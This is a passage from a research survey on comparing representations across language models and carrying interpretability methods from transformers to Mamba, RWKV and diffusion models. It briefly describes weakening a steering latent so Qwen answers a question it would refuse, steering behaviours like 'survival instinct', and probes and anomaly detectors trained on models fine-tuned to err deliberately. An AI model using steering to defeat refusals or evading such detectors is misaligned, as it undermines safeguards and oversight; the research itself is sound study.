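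One latent reserved for Qwen corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it would otherwise refuse. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

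To test whether such a latent was exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder, used it to translate the latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. A language model then judged whether the effects were alike. All the main examples received the highest score for exclusivity. The other model therefore has no equivalent direction that a linear map can find, but it may still represent the concept in some other form, as Llama may well do with the Chinese government's positions.

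These examples are a small selection, and most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already found that exclusive latents in ordinary crosscoders are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and mix several meanings. The results also vary with the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. A single run that finds nothing unusual in a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no unusual features.

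## Whether whole representations converge, and why they might

SAE training adds randomness to any comparison of latents, so some researchers skip the SAE and compare two layers directly. They run both models on the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. Because this uses only how close the inputs are to each other, the layers can have different sizes and coordinate systems, and the models can have different architectures. But a high score doesn't show which features the layers share.

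### Two ways of comparing layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the overall geometry. Put one layer's activations on *n* inputs into a table *X*, with one row per input, and the other layer's into *Y*. The products *K* = *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *L* = *YY*<sup>T</sup> then hold the similarity of every pair of inputs in each layer. CKA centres both tables and measures how well they match:

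$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle HKH,\;HLH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HLH\rVert},\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

*H* subtracts the averages, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the products. The score is 1 if the centred tables are proportional. Rotating a layer or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score, but stretching some distances more than others usually lowers it.

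Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the distances themselves and considers only which inputs are closest. If *N<sub>k</sub><sup>X</sup>*(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in layer *X*, the score is

$$S_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Suppose an image model sees six photographs and a language model reads their captions. The table lists each item's two nearest neighbours, closest first:

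| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared, *k* = 1 | Shared, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 | 2 |
| Car | taxi, bus | taxi, bus | 1 | 2 |
| Taxi | car, bus | bus, car | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | car, taxi | taxi, car | 0 | 2 |

The overlap between the same two models depends on *k*. With *k* = 2 it is 1, because both models separate animals from vehicles. With *k* = 1 it is 3/6, or 0.5, because they arrange the items within each group differently. Unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.4 for *k* = 2 and 0.2 for *k* = 1.

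### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and modalities differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. By analogy, photographs and captions are different shadows of one world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

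A study compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The study also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar.

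The agreement was modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on 1,024 pairs with the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, and found an overlap of 0.135 at *k* = 10. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

Huh and his co-authors suggest several causes. Fewer representations suit a model that must solve many tasks, and a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) highlights another of their explanations, a bias in training towards simple solutions. They also acknowledge that different sensors capture different information, which may limit convergence. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

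### How much similarity arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider models can score higher because, with a limited number of inputs, even independent activations correlate somewhat by chance. This raises CKA by an amount that grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of inputs. Deeper models can score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by chance alone.

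To correct for both, the researchers shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and take the best one. They repeat this many times and find the threshold *c* that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{cal}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but probably not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

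Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the calibration can itself remove a trend. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of layers. The chance level of CKA is not:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

PR is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is low if most of the variation lies in a few directions. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to determine the calibration threshold, and it is not necessarily the pair that produced the best score.

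Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model's best score is 0.50, but a different pair of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30. Its calibrated score is 0.29, so the larger model appears less similar. If the threshold for its best pair alone were 0.10, that pair would score 0.44.

Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models by correlating CKA with model size:

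| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the score rose faster than the threshold. In the other families the threshold rose at least as fast, but LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair also reversed the trend. The researchers had not predicted this, so their explanation is incomplete for LLaMA-1, the most dramatic case.

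When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, CKA still tended to rise with size after calibration in all four families. This result depended on how they prepared the activations. Huh's method limits extreme values before setting every vector to the same length. Without that limit, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. They conclude only that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

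### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

Gröger's comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. It links all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and counts the links that two trees share. This gives a global measure that ignores distances. The count rose with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did.

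They then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. Each link received the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where *d<sub>X</sub>* and *d<sub>Y</sub>* are its rescaled lengths in the two models. At τ = 0.1, a mismatch of 10 per cent reduces a link's weight to 0.39. The local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value at this setting and the global score to 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01 both fell to about 6 per cent, and the rise with capability weakened too. You and colleagues therefore locate the convergence in which items are related, at both scales, rather than in how far apart they are.

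The evidence for the global half of that claim is weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links two trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. Among the remaining links, they found more agreement than expected by chance but did not establish a trend with size.

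Koepke and colleagues question how much even the neighbour results show. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead set *k* to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original test had measured agreement on broad categories, like the animals and vehicles in the table of six photographs.

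Pairs of models with the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, even though a harder test would lower any score. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. On labelled photographs, longer captions improved the agreement between image and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The agreement reached 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA, which compares the ranking of distances.

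They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Contrary to the earlier trend, recent models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not match DINOv2 more closely. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks of ordinary language prediction and common sense.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the finer scale of the test, which is close to Koepke's own interpretation. In their measurements on up to 16,384 images, the size of the fall depended heavily on which models were compared. Each doubling of the collection cut the overlap at *k* = 10 by about a third between image and language models, by 14 per cent between two vision models and by less than 1 per cent between two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

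Comparisons within one modality matter most for interpretability, and their results have held up in the dispute. But the dispute has mainly concerned transformers, so it provides little evidence about new architectures. Similar neighbourhoods also don't show that two models use their activations in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues a related philosophical point, that what an internal state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it, which alignment scores don't measure.

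### What each cause would predict

The causes of recurrence matter because they lead to different expectations about new models. Wang's comparison of Pythia with Mamba can't separate them, since the two models share their data, their objective, their tokenizer and the residual stream. The table gives what each cause would predict if it acted alone:

| Cause | New architecture, same data and objective | New data | New objective |
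|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Features recur | Only features of the common structure recur | Features recur |
| Shared objective | Features recur | Features recur where the data still reward them | Features change |
| Many tasks | Features recur, especially in capable models | Features recur if the tasks need the same information | The same |
| Simple solutions | Features may change, because a different solution may be simplest | Features change if the data favour another solution | Features change if the objective favours another solution |
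| Shared parts | Features recur if the new design keeps those parts | The format stays the same, but features may change | The same |

### Shared data and natural abstractions

Image statistics probably explain much of the recurrence of early visual features. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to test the corresponding idea for language. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, and rules expand it through four levels into 16 words. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and no words in common, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract content.

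The researchers trained a separate transformer on each language and compared how the two models represented translated sentences. The representations were most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages shared more levels. The best possible predictor would show the same pattern, because it would work up from the words to the abstract symbols and then back down to the next word, and only the abstract symbols are common to both languages.

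Because the words differ, shared tokens cannot explain this similarity, though they might explain many of the matches between Pythia and Mamba. The experiment varies the data while keeping the architecture and objective fixed, and it supports the prediction that recurrence follows the structure that datasets share. A different architecture that approximates the same predictor should also develop similar representations, but the experiment did not include one.

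They also found that representations can have similar geometry without sharing directions. Even in one transformer trained on both languages, the same abstract symbol could be represented along a different direction in each language. The directions lined up only when enough training sentences mixed the two languages.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader claim about the world that produces the data. It says that the information about a system that matters "far away" from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its effect on distant things depends mostly on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that the concepts people use are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly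 the same ones.

In later work, Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which one model's concepts must be present in another's. In the simplest case, a variable Λ summarises what two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, have in common. It must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

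The bias of a coin approximately meets both conditions for two long series of tosses. Suppose another model makes the same predictions but uses its own variable *M* to explain the connection between the parts, so that the parts are independent given *M*. Λ can be computed from either part alone, and both computations give the same value. Given *M*, the two results are also independent, and independent quantities can be equal only if they are constant. *M* therefore determines Λ.

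The argument makes no assumption about architecture, so it predicts that such concepts will survive a change of architecture. They should also survive a change of data if the new data contain the same redundant information. A new objective should matter little unless it makes that information useless. But the theorem applies only to concepts that meet its conditions, and it doesn't establish how many of a language model's features do. It also allows Λ to be any function of *M*, so a method that looks for directions might miss it.

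### A shared objective and identifiability

To test the effect of the training objective, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares eight text encoders with six different kinds of pretraining. The researchers deleted random words from the encoders' input and measured how quickly performance fell. At first, the performance curves differed by 14.3 per cent on average. After all eight encoders received the same further training, which pulls related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart, the difference was 2.8 per cent.

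Tao and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the common response. Their experiment supports the claim about the objective better than the claim about architecture, because all eight encoders are variants of the transformer. The further training also gave the encoders the same data as well as the same objective. A similar response to missing words is much weaker evidence of convergence than similar layers or circuits would be. The encoders still differed considerably when the noise changed single characters, which the researchers attribute to differences in how their tokenizers split misspelt words.

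Other experiments give mixed evidence. Huh and colleagues cite work by Yamini Bansal and colleagues in which part of a vision model trained without labels worked when joined to part of a model trained with labels. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with two objectives that both pull related images together. Based on their theory, they expected the networks to agree on nearest neighbours, but all 64 pairs failed their test of agreement.

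Identifiability theorems describe what a shared objective can guarantee. They establish when a model's predictions determine its internal representation, apart from some permitted transformation. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved such a result in 2021 for a class of models that includes most language models. These models turn the text so far, *x*, into a last-layer vector *f*(*x*) and compare it with a vector *g*(*y*) for every possible next token *y*:

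$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Suppose models A and B always give exactly the same probabilities. Comparing each token with a fixed token *y*<sub>0</sub> cancels the denominator:

$$f_A(x)\cdot\big(g_A(y)-g_A(y_0)\big)=f_B(x)\cdot\big(g_B(y)-g_B(y_0)\big)$$

If the vectors have *d* dimensions, choose *d* tokens whose differences from *y*<sub>0</sub> point in independent directions in both models. Make these differences the rows of two matrices, *G<sub>A</sub>* and *G<sub>B</sub>*. Then *G<sub>A</sub> f<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) = *G<sub>B</sub> f<sub>B</sub>*(*x*), and therefore

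$$f_A(x)=G_A^{-1}G_B\,f_B(x)$$

One fixed linear map converts B's last layer into A's for every text. The proof does not depend on how the networks compute *f*, so it would apply to a transformer and a Mamba model. The guarantee no longer holds if the data or the objective changes the predictions.

However, the theorem covers only the last layer, and it assumes that the models have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions. It also requires their predictions to match exactly, which never happens in practice. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that nearly identical predictions, by the usual measure, do not guarantee similar representations. The theorem makes a linear translation between models plausible, but researchers still have to test whether one works.

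### Many tasks and simple solutions

A model trained for one narrow task can ignore most of its input, but a model trained for many tasks has to keep more of it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) includes a theorem on this effect and interprets it as showing that task diversity causes representations to converge, as long as the tasks together cover the structure underlying the data.

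On this account, a broadly capable Mamba model should resemble a broadly capable transformer more than a narrow transformer does. Huh's result for 78 vision models fits that prediction, but it is only a correlation, and the more capable models may also be larger or trained on more similar data. A clean test would be to train several architectures on the same data and change only the number of tasks.

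Even a complete set of tasks determines what information a model needs, not the form in which it stores it. A linear autoencoder is a simple example. It compresses an input *x* with a matrix *E* and rebuilds it with a matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *V*,

$$(WV^{-1})(VE)\,x=WE\,x$$

so infinitely many internal representations give the same output. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of these networks from different starting points. Without any added preference among solutions, none of the 48 pairs at each finite sample size met their standard for CKA or neighbour sets, however much data they used. With a penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples upwards.

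The penalty, one explicit form of a bias towards simple solutions, made the networks agree where more data had not. The evidence from larger networks is less clear, because image classifiers trained on 250,000 images agreed on nearest neighbours in all 96 pairs even without the penalty.

Architectures that share a bias towards simplicity may still learn different solutions, because a solution that is simple for one may be awkward for another. For example, the attention design affected whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and induction takes different forms in Mamba and in transformers. Of the five causes, the bias towards simplicity gives the strongest reason to expect the same algorithm in a different form.

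### Shared architectural parts

The residual stream could make models similar because it encourages them to store information as a sum of contributions that many later layers can use. In 2021 Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that when they removed the connections that carry the residual stream past one block of a vision transformer, the layers before that block became much less similar to those after it. They did not test whether separately trained models also became less similar to each other.

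If the residual stream were the main cause of the similarity, transformers and Mamba models would still have similar representations because both have residual streams. Similarity would fall in an architecture without a residual stream, even with the same data and objective. New data would change the features but not the additive format.

At least some features recur across vision networks that have no residual stream. Olah and his co-authors showed curve detectors in four vision networks, of which only ResNetV2-50 has a residual stream. For language models, the missing experiment would compare Pythia with a model trained on the same text with the same objective, but without a residual stream.

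## Interpretability methods tried on other architectures

Similar features and similar geometry are only indirect evidence that a method will carry over. Since 2024, researchers have tested this directly by applying methods developed on transformers to other architectures. The most useful tests also run the method on a transformer of similar size and training. Few interpretability methods work perfectly even on transformers, so without that comparison, a weak result on Mamba may be wrongly blamed on its architecture.

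### Steering recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent architecture that uses a form of linear attention. Its closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text.

One of the methods was contrastive activation addition, a form of steering. The researchers used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. They ran each question once with the answer that shows the behaviour *z* and once with the other answer, then averaged the difference in the residual stream at the answer letter:

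$$v_\ell=\mathbb E[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb E[h_\ell\mid \text{not } z]$$

Adding a multiple of *v<sub>ℓ</sub>* to layer *ℓ* should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely. The procedure needed no changes for Mamba and RWKV, because both have a residual stream.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). These maxima are only roughly comparable because they come from different behaviours, but Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the behaviours. Sycophancy barely changed in either model. All the effects are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each steering strength.

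Results were similar for the larger models. Steering changed some behaviours less in the 7-billion-parameter RWKV than in Llama 2, but more predictably. In Llama 2, stronger steering sometimes had a smaller or opposite effect.

Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because they compress earlier text into a state that a researcher can edit. They therefore tried the same calculation on the state instead of the residual stream. Steering the state worked in both architectures, but combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly, and the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

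State steering is more convenient than ordinary steering in one way. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token the model generates, but the researchers could change RWKV's state once, just before its reply, and the state carried the change forward. In one example, this made the model tell a story about dogs in French. In another, steering strongly towards the style of a text message made the model write only "U ok?" as its story.

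### Reading predictions from middle layers

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, *h*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>), and the lens simply leaves out the remaining updates. The tuned lens first applies a linear correction, trained separately for each layer to bring the result closer to the model's final prediction:

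$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,\qquad \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

*W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token.

Paulo and colleagues expected the lens to carry over because it depends on pre-norm residual blocks, which Mamba and RWKV share with recent transformers. In this design, each layer normalises its input before using it, then adds its output to the unnormalised stream. The stream therefore stays a running sum that each layer can move closer to the final prediction. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition, and the researchers were unsure whether the lens suits that design. By this reasoning, the lens could suit a recurrent model better than an old transformer.

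In Mamba, RWKV and the transformer Pythia, all trained on the Pile, the tuned lens predicted the next token better at each successive layer and beat the logit lens at every layer. But its predictions were worse for Mamba than for the other models at the same relative depth. The researchers think this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. As a result, in the earliest layers the lens mostly returns the word the model has just read.

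### Probing for answers a model does not give

For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the models' activations for easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the probes could still recover the correct answer.

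They also built an anomaly detector, which combines the probes' outputs from every layer and measures how far a new example lies from the easy "Alice" ones. It should assign larger distances to "Bob" examples. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
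| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The probes did slightly better on Mamba than on BTLM. The paper's summary table shows a much larger lead for logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements, 0.76 to 0.52, but the 0.52 seems to be a copying error. The appendix gives BTLM's average as 0.71, and 0.52 is its score on one arithmetic task.

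The anomaly detector did slightly worse on Mamba on average, but the gap was larger on some tasks. With difference-in-means probes, it was almost perfect on BTLM for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but scored 0.93 and 0.88 on Mamba. The method carried over without modification, but that difference would matter to someone who relied on the detector as an alarm.

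### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

All three methods read or change whole vectors, regardless of which components produced them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used Mamba and Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters to test methods that do depend on the components.

To find where Mamba recalls a fact, they ran it on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then on the same prompt about Pelé. They restored one activation from the original run and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

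$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the original run and 0.1 after the swap. If restoring an activation raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect (IE) of that activation is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, the largest effects in Mamba were at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work had found the same two sites in GPT models. The components at these sites were harder to match between the two architectures. In transformers, feed-forward parts matter at the early site, and attention mostly at the late one. Mamba has no separate feed-forward parts, and Sharma and colleagues found no component with a strong effect only at the early site.

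This left them with a choice when they tried to edit facts. The editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. It takes the key *k* for a subject, finds a value *v* that would make the model give the new answer, and makes a small change to the matrix:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives *v*, and a suitable choice of *u* limits the effect on other keys. In transformers, *W* is in a feed-forward layer.

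The researchers tried editing three matrices in each Mamba block: one that feeds the convolution and state, one that controls a gate, and one that produces the block's output. They tested 2,000 edits, checking whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it stayed that way when the prompt was reworded, and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits to all three matrices scored high in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix scored best overall.

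The editing method carried over, but the gate matrix was a worse place to apply it, because edits there became much less reliable at certain middle layers. The gate had seemed the natural counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward layer. Like that layer, it does not pass its output through the components that mix tokens, and its effects are concentrated at the subject's last token.

Sharma and colleagues replaced the computation that leads from a subject to an answer with a linear formula estimated from five examples. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It failed in both models for relations with many possible answers.

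Attention knock-out was the least successful adaptation. In a transformer, the method stops information from passing from one chosen token to another. Mamba's convolution, non-linear function and changing state make it hard to remove one token's contribution to another. The adapted method instead stopped a token's information from reaching any later token, by replacing one of its internal activations with an average. The results resembled the flow of information in GPT models, but this cruder intervention also disturbed the tokens in between, so it could not isolate the role of the last token as the original method can.

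Sharma and colleagues suggest that training models to read from left to right produces the recall pattern in both architectures. A model can first identify a subject at the end of the subject's name, so it retrieves facts there that later text may require. They expect the same pattern in future models trained this way, but their explanation gives no reason to expect it in diffusion models, which have a different training objective.

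### Indirect object identification in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, applied circuit-finding methods to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They used a harder version of the indirect object identification task, in which three people go somewhere, two of them give away an object, and the model has to name the third as the recipient. The model answered correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

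Several interventions pointed to layer 39 of the model's 48 layers. In one, they stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, then restored this ability one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. For every template and name change they tried, they had to restore layers 39 and 15. Layer 39's convolution moves each name to the next token, the same delay that researchers later found in Mamba's induction circuit.

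They used that knowledge to change the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the layer's internal activations one token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. Editing the activations at the name itself, as one naturally would in a transformer, would probably have missed most of the information.

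Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted edge attribution patching, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once. They used connections between whole layers, which the residual stream makes possible, whereas the connections used in GPT-2 often run between attention heads. They scored each connection separately at each token position. The method found a small set of connections that kept accuracy at 85 per cent, and another automated tool then pruned the parts inside each layer without lowering accuracy.

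The tools therefore ran successfully, but the resulting explanation is much less complete than the one for GPT-2 small, where researchers assigned roles to most of the important heads. In Mamba, what layer 15 and the layers after 39 do remains unexplained. Some of this difference may be due to the effort put into each study, and some to Mamba's architecture, which has no attention patterns to help researchers guess what a component does. The study did not compare Mamba with a transformer on the same three-name prompts.

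Mamba's convolution is designed to cover the current token and the three before it, but its weights for the furthest token were always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. An architecture's design is therefore not always a reliable guide to what a trained model can do.

### Relevance propagation needed new rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a prediction by dividing the output score among the words or pixels of the input. It works backwards through the network, and each layer should pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that a basic version of the method breaks this conservation rule in three parts of Mamba.

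The simplest case is the gate, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose both equal *x*, so the output is *x*². When *x* is 3, the output is 9. The basic method multiplies the input by the gradient, which is 2*x* = 6, and gets a relevance of 18, twice the right amount. The researchers fixed this by treating half of the product as a constant when they compute the gradient:

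$$y=\tfrac12 z_A z_B+\tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

This gives 9, as it should. The other two parts are the SiLU function and the state update, whose coefficients depend on the current token. For the state update, the method now treats those coefficients as fixed:

$$h_t=[A_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_{t-1}+[B_t]_{\text{const}}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=[C_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_t$$

To find out whether the new explanations were any good, the researchers removed parts of the input in order of supposed importance, and then in the reverse order. A good explanation should produce a large difference between the two. On a version of Mamba for images, the scores were:

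| Explanation method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.001 |
| Input times gradient | −0.018 |
| LRP with rules developed for earlier architectures | 2.548 |
| Mamba's implicit attention combined with gradients | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the new rule for the state | 0.144 |

A method can fail badly while still appearing to work. Without the state rule (last row), the program still produces a map of important pixels, but the map is almost as uninformative as a random one. On film reviews, leaving out the same rule lowered the score from 1.978 to 0.577. The main comparison shows that the new rules help a great deal on Mamba. It doesn't include a matched transformer, so it doesn't show whether explanations of Mamba are as good as the best ones for transformers.

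### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion language models

On each pass over a text, a masked diffusion language model predicts tokens for all the masked positions, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They compared these SAEs with SAEs for two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, using the same training text, dictionary size and type of SAE.

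The SAE needed no redesign, but the researchers had to decide which activations to collect. In an ordinary model, every activation comes from a visible token, whereas a diffusion model's input is partly masked, and the masked share changes from step to step. The researchers masked a random share of each text and trained one kind of SAE on activations at masked positions and another on activations at visible positions.

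They then replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's prediction error on masked tokens:

$$\Delta\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{with SAE}}-\mathcal L_{\text{original}}$$

In an ordinary model, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally increases the error, because the reconstruction loses some information. In the early layers of both diffusion models, an SAE with few active latents could lower the error. This effect was weak or absent in the ordinary models.

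Researchers treat a small rise in error as a sign that the SAE has preserved the information the model uses. If the error falls, the SAE has changed the computation, even if the change helps. The SAE may be removing noise that partly masked text introduces, but this is a guess. In these layers, low error does not reliably show that the SAE is faithful to the original model, so reconstruction accuracy and causal tests matter more.

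Wang and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and checked whether the descriptions predicted which passages activate it. Many latents passed, but SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can pass similar tests, so steering is stronger evidence. Steering again had to be adapted because these models process the same text many times. The researchers added a latent's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, at every position in Dream and only at the masked positions in LLaDA.

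They scored the results by how much more strongly the text expressed the latent's concept, plus 0.3 times the improvement in fluency. The combined scores for Qwen and Dream were:

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE for masked positions | Dream, SAE for visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
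| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream did better than Qwen at every layer except 14. Up to that layer, steering strengthened the concept about as much in both models, and Dream's advantage came from losing less fluency. Steering strengthened the concept more in Dream only in the last two layers, and at layer 23 only with the SAE for masked positions. The comparison is also not quite equal. Both models were steered over the same range of strengths, but Dream, a diffusion model, was steered again at each step, so the total amount of intervention differed.

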